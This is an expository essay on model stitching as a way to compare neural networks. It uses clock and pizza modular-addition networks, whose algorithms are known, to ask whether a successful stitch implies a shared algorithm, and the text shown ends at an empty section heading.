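# Networks with known, different algorithms as test cases for model stitching

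## What model stitching tests and why it needs networks with known algorithms

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining part of one to part of the other. A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate lists are the network's activations. To stitch two networks, a researcher takes the first layers of one and the last layers of the other, puts a small trainable map between them, and measures how well the hybrid does the task that both networks do. Researchers have often taken good performance by the hybrid as a sign that the two networks work alike inside.

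Researchers can't check that interpretation for most networks, because nobody knows how they work inside. A few small networks are exceptions. Networks trained to add whole numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, can learn either of two known algorithms, called the clock and the pizza. In some other networks, the experimenters wrote the algorithm in themselves. Researchers can use pairs of such networks to test whether stitching distinguishes networks that run different algorithms from networks that run the same one.

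### Building a stitched network

Model stitching starts with two trained networks, A and B, that do the same task on the same inputs. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) calls A the sender and B the receiver.

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their own weights can change.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Write A₁ for the part of A up to the cut and A₂ for the rest, and B₁ and B₂ for the matching parts of B. On an input x, the uncut networks compute A₂(A₁(x)) and B₂(B₁(x)).
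3. Insert a trainable map s, the stitching layer or simply the stitch, between A₁ and B₂.
4. Train s and nothing else.
5. Evaluate the result on inputs that played no part in the training.

The stitched network is therefore

B₂ ∘ s ∘ A₁

where ∘ means that the map on its right acts first. The stitch is nearly always affine: it multiplies the sender's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In an image network the same small matrix acts at every position in the picture, and in a Transformer (the design behind current language models) it acts on every token, or piece of text, separately.

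The usual score is the stitching penalty, the accuracy that the receiver loses when the sender's layers replace its own:

stitching penalty = accuracy(B) − accuracy(B₂ ∘ s ∘ A₁)

If B alone is right on 95% of test inputs and the stitched network is right on 93%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The penalty can be negative if the sender's early layers are better than the ones they replace. Strictly, the penalty is defined using the best stitch of the permitted kind, but training may not find that stitch, so a measured penalty may be too high.

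There are two common ways to train s. Task-loss matching trains it to make the stitched network's final answers correct:

choose s to minimise E[ ℓ( B₂(s(A₁(x))), y ) ]

Here y is the correct answer for x, ℓ is a measure of error, and E stands for the average over the training data. Direct matching ignores the answers and fits the sender's activations to the activations that the receiver itself would have had on the same input:

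choose s to minimise E[ ‖ s(A₁(x)) − B₁(x) ‖² ]

Both names come from *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021). Direct matching with a linear stitch is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it needs no gradual training. If the rows of matrices P and Q hold the sender's and receiver's activations on the same inputs, the best linear map is P⁺Q, where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P (a generalization of the inverse to matrices that may not have one).

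Stitching results depend a good deal on the choice of objective. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but started from different random weights. On ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, task-loss matching nearly recovered the receiver's accuracy, while direct matching did fairly well at some layers and collapsed at others. Direct matching by least squares doesn't account for which differences affect the receiver's later layers, so it can reduce large differences that don't matter and leave small ones that do. For this reason, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) call direct matching potentially too "penalizing" in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They call matching at the output potentially too "forgiving", because the stitch can exploit irregularities in the receiver's decision rule.

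### From shared visual information to "all roads lead to Rome"

The method goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which tested whether two differently trained image networks capture the same visual information. It replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with those of other networks and used a trained map to connect the two parts. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of the test images. With one layer taken from another network trained on the same ImageNet photographs, the error stayed at 43%, and with five layers it rose to 50%. When the layers came from a network trained on Places, a collection of pictures of scenes, the error was also 43% with one layer but 65% with five. Without the trained map, the hybrid of the two ImageNet networks misclassified more than 99% of images, as one would expect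 if the two networks store similar features in different places.

They concluded that early layers are generic codes for images, that later layers are more specific to the task, and that even the worst hybrid did far better than chance. They drew no conclusions about the steps either network took to reach its answer.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to compare two extreme scenarios: "snowflakes", in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals, and "Anna Karenina", in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. Their results favoured the second. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer they tried, with an increase in error of at most about 3%. Networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched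 into a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures with a penalty of up to 5%. They also found that the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, giving a negative penalty.

Bansal and colleagues take the low penalties as evidence that training favours solutions with essentially the same internal representations, although different solutions could in principle "compute the classification decision in different ways", for instance by memorising particular training examples. They also say that two networks of the same design with very different internals would fail to stitch. Image classifiers are poorly suited to testing this prediction, because the test requires networks whose internals are known to be very different.

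They tried to keep the stitch from doing the computation itself. A powerful enough map between the networks can learn to turn any activations into any others, and a low penalty then reflects the stitch rather than the networks. Lenc and Vedaldi had made a related mathematical observation. If the sender's activations still determine the whole input, a perfect map to the receiver's activations always exists, because the map can reconstruct the input and run B₁ on it. The existence of a map can therefore be informative only if the map is simple.

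This is why stitches are restricted to linear or affine maps, and why a standard control replaces the sender with an untrained network with random weights. When Bansal and colleagues ran this control, the penalty was high, especially at deep cuts, so their stitches could not build good features out of arbitrary ones. When they instead retrained all the layers after the cut, trained and random senders could give similar results. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using the same random-network test to measure how much unwanted learning the stitch contributes.

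The control is less reliable near the input, where random senders sometimes stitched well. Random early layers do little damage to an image, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a stitch can easily undo it, which would explain the result. A low penalty after the first layer or two is therefore weak evidence that A and B are similar. At the two extremes a low penalty is no evidence at all, because the stitched network can be B itself if the cut is before the first layer, or A itself if the cut is after the last.

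### Three conclusions from one success

When two networks are successfully stitched at their middle layers, one could draw at least three different conclusions, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

The most cautious interpretation of a successful stitch is that A's activations, after the map s, can replace B's at this layer without much loss on this task and these inputs. This claim adds little to the measurement itself. It also applies in only one direction, since stitching A into B may work even if the reverse fails.

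A somewhat bolder conclusion is that both networks' activations share the information about the input that the receiver's later layers need, in a form the stitch can extract. Hernandez and colleagues argue similarly that representations which can serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information. *KLAS* (2026), a paper on combining networks to trade accuracy against computation, also treats high accuracy after stitching as a sign that the sender's activations contain enough task-relevant information for the receiver, even if the two sets of activations differ in geometry. This seems right, provided the stitch is weak and the random-sender control fails as it should.

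Interchangeability does not imply the strongest conclusion, which is that the networks share an algorithm, meaning that both reach the answer by the same intermediate steps. The example of a shop bill shows why.

Two clerks work out the total for three items with 20% tax. Ann adds the tax to each price and then sums the results, while Bill sums the prices and then adds the tax. For items at 10, 20 and 30, Ann has written 12, 24 and 36 halfway through, Bill has written 60, and both end with 72. Suppose Bill finishes the job from Ann's numbers. A simple linear rule adds her three numbers and divides by 1.2, which gives 60, and Bill adds the tax to get 72. The rule works for any three prices, so the stitching penalty is zero. Direct matching also succeeds, because the rule reproduces exactly what Bill would have written. Yet the clerks follow different procedures, and the stitch computes the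 untaxed subtotal, which Ann never does.

In the opposite direction, Bill's slip holds only the number 60, while Ann's half-finished work should consist of three taxed prices. Nobody can recover those prices from their sum, but a stitch trained only on correct totals doesn't have to. It can multiply 60 by 1.2 and produce the slip 72, 0, 0, which Ann sums to 72. The total is right, even though there may be no real bill in the shop where one item accounts for the whole cost and the other two are free.

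Direct matching would behave differently here. If the items come in random order, its best guess for each taxed price is a third of the total, so it would give Ann 24, 24, 24. This fits her true slip (12, 24, 36) poorly, but the final answer is still 72. Direct matching therefore gives two measures that can disagree, the error of the fit and the accuracy of the stitched network. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) reports both for this reason. That study, of image networks, also found that task-loss matching often rates a layer as less similar to itself than to some other layer.

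The formula B₂ ∘ s ∘ A₁ shows the gap between the cautious conclusion and the bold one, because it omits the sender's later layers, A₂, and the receiver's early layers, B₁. Under task-loss matching, neither A₂ nor B₁ helps train the stitch or produce the stitched network's answers. B₁ runs only in the uncut receiver, whose accuracy is the baseline for the penalty. Direct matching also runs B₁ to fit the stitch, but it uses only B₁'s output, and two procedures can produce the same output by different steps. The experiment tests whether the first half of one procedure can provide usable input to the second half of another.

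*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) likewise concludes that a successful stitch between two neural networks does not necessarily mean that they perform a task in the same way. It gives several reasons. The test runs in one direction. The stitch needs to produce only a few activation patterns that are sufficient for each answer, so it can ignore the natural variety of the receiver's own activations, as the slip 72, 0, 0 ignores the variety of real bills. The stitch can also use parts of the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own output, like a note in the margin of Ann's slip that she never reads.

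Stitching could still be useful evidence about algorithms if networks with different algorithms usually fail to stitch in practice, even though failure isn't inevitable. Testing whether they do requires networks with known algorithms.

### What a ground-truth case must supply

A ground-truth case is a pair of networks whose algorithms are known from evidence independent of stitching. It must meet three conditions to be useful.

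Both networks must do the task equally well. Otherwise the penalty reflects both how good the sender's early layers are and how they work. The negative penalties that Bansal and colleagues found illustrate this problem, since a sender trained on more data can lower the receiver's error whatever algorithm either network runs.

Researchers must identify each network's algorithm without relying on stitching. They may have built the network by hand, derived its behaviour mathematically, or analysed a trained network and confirmed by intervention that its parts work as proposed. A hand-built network's algorithm is known by construction, but the algorithm attributed to a trained network is a claim that later work may revise, so a surprising stitching result could mean that the claim was wrong.

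The test case must also state the level of description at which the algorithms differ. Ann and Bill do the same thing if we describe only the prices they start with and the taxed total they produce, but not if we describe their sequence of sums and multiplications. Similarly, any two networks that solve a task share an algorithm at the coarsest level of description, but hardly any two do when compared weight by weight. "Same" and "different" therefore have a definite meaning only after we specify which intermediate steps count.

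With those conditions met, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The stitch succeeds | The stitch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Same algorithm** | Fits the view that success indicates a shared algorithm | A miss: the networks agree and stitching does not show it |
| **Different algorithms** | A counterexample: success without a shared algorithm | Fits the view that stitching separates algorithms |

If stitching tracked algorithms, networks with the same algorithm would stitch well and networks with different algorithms would not, but either result alone is weak evidence. Two networks with the same algorithm might stitch well only because any two networks do. A failure between networks with different algorithms could have an unrelated cause, such as a stitch with too few dimensions, so it is stronger evidence if a pair with the same algorithm stitches well under identical conditions.

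When stitching fails to detect a known similarity, researchers should check the stitch before blaming the method. The two networks may represent the shared quantities in forms that no affine map connects. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 stitches started at random with 50 started from the least-squares fit, and some of the random ones got stuck. Balogh and Jelasity criticize task-loss matching but still consider it suitable for showing a lack of similarity. That is reasonable, since it searches directly for any map that makes the receiver succeed, but a failure is evidence only about the maps that the stitch could represent and training could find.

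A counterexample is the most informative of the four. A single sound counterexample refutes the claim that successful stitching implies a shared algorithm, but not the weaker claim that it makes a shared algorithm more likely.

Stitching can also succeed partially. If a hybrid misclassifies 65% of images and the receiver alone misclassifies 43%, the result is not a clear success or a clear failure. It helps to compare the hybrid's penalty with the penalty between networks that have the same algorithm but different random starting weights, and with the penalty for a random sender. If a pair with different algorithms has a penalty close to the same-algorithm value, the pair has stitched for practical purposes.

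The weaker claim, that success raises the probability of a shared algorithm, depends on how the two rows of the table compare. Suppose 95% of same-algorithm pairs stitch successfully. If only 10% of different-algorithm pairs do, a success multiplies the odds of a shared algorithm by 9.5. If 90% do, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

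## Clock and pizza: two algorithms for modular addition

Adding two whole numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 makes 1. Most of the networks discussed below add modulo 59. Such a network takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check a trained network on all of them.

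At the start of training the network has no information about the order of the numbers. During training it learns a list of values for each number t, the embedding E_t. In many trained networks these embeddings place the 59 numbers evenly around a circle. In two suitably chosen coordinates,

E_t = (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. With k = 17, going from t to t + 1 covers 17/59 of a full turn. Because 59 is prime, every k from 1 to 58 puts each number at a different point on the circle. A network usually has several of these circles, each with a different frequency.

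### The clock multiplies the two codes

Adding numbers modulo p amounts to adding their angles on the circle, since a full turn changes nothing. The network has the sines and cosines of the angles, however, and not the angles themselves. To get the sine and cosine of the sum it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

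Every term on the right multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. This multiplication is what distinguishes the clock algorithm. Once the network has the two results, it compares them with the code of each candidate answer c:

logit(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. This last step is linear, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights.

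Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the algorithm in a one-layer Transformer trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). Attention, which moves information between tokens, can multiply because it computes a weight from the inputs and applies it to a vector that also depends on the inputs. The network then applies a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In this network, attention and the ReLU layer together compute the products.

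The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Activations along ten directions in the ReLU layer, two per frequency, closely approximated cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only these ten directions halved the network's error, while removing only these made it do worse than uniform guessing. They also replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with trigonometric formulas fitted to those outputs, which raised the error by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. These experiments, none of which relied on stitching, are strong evidence that the network computes these cosines and sines of the sum and gets its answers from them.

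### The pizza averages them

A network that can only add the two codes, and not multiply them, has another way to the answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found it in networks very similar to the one above. It starts from the average of the two codes:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average is a point inside the circle. The second factor gives its direction, which is half the angle of the sum, and the first factor gives its distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. If the first factor is negative, the point lies on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and the region around each line looks like two facing slices of a pizza.

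To get from this point to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling turns half the angle of the sum into the whole angle. It also removes the ambiguity about the side, because two directions 180° apart end up 360° apart, and so point the same way.

Absolute values are enough to do this, at least approximately, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ for every angle θ. If the average has coordinates (x, y), then

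|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b)

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin w(a+b)

Comparing these two values with the code of each c, as in the clock, gives

logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU neurons supply absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks don't use exactly the two formulas above, though. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out what the ReLU layer does in a pizza network with p = 59. Each neuron has one main frequency and a preferred direction φ. It is active when the average points within 90° of φ, and it then adds to the logits a wave pointing in the direction 2φ. The preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over many neurons approximates an integral:

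∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn. For the four frequencies of the main network, the sum over actual neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%.

An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports the claim that the computation relies on absolute values. He, Wang and colleagues trained a network that adds the two inputs before its ReLU layer, with p = 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value or x². With x or x³, which keep the sign of their input, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the 1 in 23 expected from guessing.

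### A worked example on a clock face

The case p = 12 and k = 1 shows the difference between the algorithms. Here the number t sits at an angle of 30° × t. The table gives the code of the sum, which the clock algorithm computes by multiplying, and the average, which the pizza algorithm starts from.

| Inputs | Answer | Clock: code of the sum | Pizza: average of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.43, 0.75) |
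| 7 and 9 | 4 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.43, −0.75) |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |

For 1 and 3, the average points at 60°. The first absolute-value formula gives 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32, and the second gives (1.18 − 0.32)/√2 = 0.61. The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117°, and the nearest number is 4, at 120°. For 7 and 9, whose sum is also 4 on a clock face, the average is on the opposite side of the centre. Its coordinates differ from those of the first average only in sign, so the absolute values are the same and the answer is again 4.

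The last two rows show pairs that the clock algorithm can add but the pizza algorithm cannot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their codes cancel and average to (0, 0). The same happens with 2 and 8. Because both pairs have the same average, no later computation can determine whether the answer is 8 or 10.

### Why networks use several circles

Because p = 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. But at frequency 17, two inputs that are 26 apart are almost opposite, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| shrinks to 0.03. The correct answer still has the highest logit in principle, but its lead is so small that a small inaccuracy can erase it.

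Another circle solves this, because inputs that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another. One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied has main circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs 26 apart, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. When the researchers kept only one circle in this network's embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with the three circles in its six leading components it got 91.4%. (They also report 99.7% for the three main circles, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.)

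Clock networks also benefit from several frequencies, for a different reason. At frequency 17, the number 7 places from the correct answer is next to it on the circle, and its logit is 0.994, against 1 for the correct answer. Summed over frequencies 17, 3 and 44, these logits are 0.56 and 3, because the waves all peak at the correct answer but mostly don't line up elsewhere. A few frequencies are enough. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the number needed for a safe margin grows only with the logarithm of p. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five.

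Even combining all the frequencies doesn't fully remove the effect of the pizza algorithm's extra factor. He and colleagues analysed an idealised network that uses squares in place of absolute values and contains every frequency equally. Its logits peak at a + b, but they also have false peaks at 2a and 2b. These are only half as high, so the network still answers correctly.

Pizza networks often have another remedy for the main circle's weakness on nearly opposite inputs, which complicates the clock and pizza labels. Alongside a circle of frequency k, they have a fainter circle of frequency 2k, on which those inputs lie close together. The fainter circle contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), where w is the angular frequency of the original circle. When the inputs are nearly opposite on the original circle, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the correct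 answer.

### How to tell which algorithm a network runs

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer Transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, meaning its attention weights are fixed and equal, so it adds information from the two inputs and cannot use attention to multiply. Model B has ordinary learned attention. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and for later experiments they kept only networks that got all the remaining pairs right.

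They used two metrics to label networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in either input's embedding. To compute it, one takes the gradients of the logit for c with respect to E_a and E_b, finds the cosine of the angle between them, and averages that cosine over many choices of a, b and c (100 random ones in the experiments). In the pizza the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the metric is 100%. In the clock each gradient depends on the other input, and the cosine works out to cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

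Model A scored 99.37%, so it fits the pizza algorithm very well. Model B, at 33.36%, is clearly not using the pizza algorithm, but it is also some way from the ideal clock.

Distance irrelevance concerns the logit of the correct answer. In the pizza formula this logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it depends only on the difference between the inputs. One measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference, averages this over all differences, and divides by its variation over all pairs:

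distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation at a fixed a−b) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

A distance irrelevance near 0 means that the difference between a and b determines the correct answer's logit, as in a pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks. High values are harder to interpret because an ideal clock gives every correct answer the same logit, which leaves no variation to measure. Model B's correct logits, however, varied with a + b, which the researchers attribute to an imperfect final step. They treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out a clock.

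A more direct test compares the logits with the two formulas. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles in turn and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all its logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance of a perfect pizza by the same measure, so the 75% does not measure how much Model A uses the clock algorithm.

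When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their constant-attention network instead of to single circles, the ranking reversed, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 for the clock formula and 0.86 for the pizza formula. They attribute this to the fainter circles of double frequency, which strengthen the pizza's logits where they are weak and make the total look like a clock's. When they counted only the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the pizza formula reached 0.99 and the clock formula dropped to 0.85. A network can compute its answer by averaging and still produce clock-like logits, so its outputs alone are a poor guide to which algorithm it uses.

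### Between the two algorithms, and outside them

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between Model A and Model B. They replaced the attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1−α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. In one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding), low rates produced pizzas and high rates clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

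Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network is a clock or a pizza. After several attempts at width 1,024, the researchers obtained a network with fully learned attention that is a pizza on both metrics, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Near the transition between clocks and pizzas, there may also be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. A hybrid would be a bad choice for a stitching test because it has no single algorithm to compare.

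Most networks that learn this task fit neither the clock nor the pizza description. Of the one-layer networks that reached full validation accuracy, 34.31% had circular codes by the researchers' criterion, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left identifying the algorithms these networks use to later work.

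A stitching test therefore needs a separate label for each network, based on circular codes and clear values on both metrics. The label also applies only at a particular level of description. Clock and pizza networks start from the same kind of code and end with logits that peak at the same answer, but they combine the two codes differently in between. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its dependence on a − b rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons, because any symmetric linear combination of the two codes contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2).

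Although the labels were chosen carefully, McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither metric always separates networks with constant attention from networks with learned attention.

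## Whether clock and pizza networks really run different algorithms

Stitching a clock network to a pizza network tests the method only if the two networks run different algorithms. In two 2025 papers, a group based mainly at McGill University and Mila disputed that they do. McCracken and colleagues argue that all the networks they trained on modular addition follow one general scheme. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add that clock and pizza networks have nearly the same activations at the layer where they should differ most.

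### One scheme for every network

The scheme is named after the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one problem about remainders into several smaller ones. On a clock face, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11, so one can add 7 and 10 by adding their remainders. Dividing by 3 leaves 1 and 1, which sum to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 3 and 2, which sum to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 5 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

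This can't work directly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with their circles. Their account starts from what they call a simple neuron, whose pre-activation (the value that goes into its ReLU) is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where w = 2πk/p

Both waves have the same frequency k. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. According to He and colleagues, training gives each neuron a single frequency, and the random starting weights determine which one.

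Neurons with different frequencies look very different when plotted against 0, 1, 2 and so on, but reordering the numbers removes the difference. At frequency 17, the numbers 0 and 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves 1 after division by 59. Listing the numbers in steps of 7 (0, 7, 14, 21 and so on) makes each frequency-17 wave rise and fall only once over the whole list, as if its frequency were 1. Every frequency has a step size that does this. After the reordering, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention look similar.

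An approximate coset is a run of neighbours in the reordered list. At frequency 17, one run around the number 10 is 55, 3, 10, 17, 24. At frequency 3, neighbours are 20 apart, and a run of the same length is 29, 49, 10, 30, 50. Only 10 is in both runs, so two frequencies are enough to identify it. Real neurons respond over longer runs, and most strongly near the middle, so a network adds up response strengths, whereas the theorem compares lists. McCracken and colleagues call the general scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The network uses neurons at each of a few frequencies to mark runs that contain the answer, then combines the marks.

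They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In most of their training settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons did not lower accuracy. They also trained networks to add modulo 66, which does have smaller factors, and all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

These results are good evidence that the scheme describes the networks, but weaker evidence that clock and pizza are the same algorithm, because the scheme would describe both even if they differed. The proof that neurons respond on approximate cosets requires only that they compute periodic waves, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that it covers any sinusoidal neuron. It would therefore cover a neuron that received exactly cos w(a+b), as in an ideal clock. They compare their scheme to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that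 programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the scheme uses.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, which concerns the activations themselves. It rests on a theorem about all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. Suppose each of these neurons has equal phases, φ₁ = φ₂ = φ. Then its pre-activation is

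N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

Since φ is constant for each neuron, the whole group depends on the inputs only through two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's average. Plotted as points over all pairs of inputs, they fill a disc.

If the two phases are independent, the group depends on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one direction around it for each input. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc. This loses the order of the inputs, because 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc.

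The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple, that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, and that they can take a continuous range of values. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that these assumptions rule out the clock's own representation, in which the activations would be (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)) and all pairs with the same answer would share one point on a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

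The theorem alone can't settle whether clock and pizza networks run different algorithms. Its first assumption, that neurons are simple, already rules out the clock's circle, because a simple neuron contains no product of a wave in a with a wave in b. The conclusion therefore depends on whether neurons in trained networks are simple.

To check, the researchers downloaded one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They took the neurons of one frequency from each network and found the directions in which their pre-activations varied most. In both networks, the points formed a disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. This leaves less than 1% for everything else, including any cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) terms that a clock should have. If the neurons were simple but their two phases differed by 20°, the disc would account for only about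 97% of the variance, so the phases must be nearly equal in both networks.

For comparison, they also trained two kinds of network without attention. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings before its ReLU layer, and its activations formed the same disc. MLP-Concat places the embeddings side by side, so its first layer can treat them differently. Its pre-activations varied along four directions, each accounting for about a quarter of the variance, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

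After the ReLU, the clock network's neurons were generally most active when a and b were close together, like those of the pizza network. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on the difference between the inputs as a distinguishing feature of pizza networks, but they measured it in the logit of the correct answer. The heatmaps that show this dependence in the neurons add up all the neurons of one frequency. The network never computes that sum, so its logits need not show the same dependence.

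### Comparisons across hundreds of networks

Two downloaded networks could be unusual, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more with a single hidden layer. According to the main text, they trained 703 in total across four architectures, but according to the appendices, they trained 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. They recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b.

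The pairs lay almost exactly on the diagonal in MLP-Add, scattered slightly around it in the networks with constant and learned attention, and spread much more widely in MLP-Concat. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. They also applied it to the two metrics that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate clocks from pizzas. The table gives the results, which are comparable within a column but not between columns.

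| Architectures compared | Pair with highest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
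| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column, though even the smallest difference is statistically significant. For the highest activations, the table gives 0.034 and a figure caption in the paper gives 0.024, but either value would be the smallest in its column.

Another comparison is less favourable to the claim that three of the four architectures are nearly the same. The researchers measured how far each neuron's centre of activity (its average position weighted by activation) lay from the diagonal. On this measure, constant attention was slightly further from MLP-Add (0.77) than from MLP-Concat (0.70). MLP-Add's neurons lie almost exactly on the diagonal, so even modest scatter in another architecture makes it look different from MLP-Add.

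For networks with one, two and three layers, the researchers compared shapes using Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 networks of each kind. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both kinds of attention mostly produced discs, while MLP-Concat produced a torus. In later layers, MLP-Add and the attention networks produced either discs or circles, and MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle. Learned attention differed from constant attention only in producing somewhat fewer discs after the first layer.

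Betti numbers are a coarse test, however. A disc has the same Betti numbers as a straight line or a single point, so networks can match on them but arrange their activations very differently. The method also has trouble detecting small holes. Some networks appeared to have discs in their logits, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a small hole. The variance measurements are therefore better evidence for the disc than the Betti numbers.

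### What the older metrics still separate

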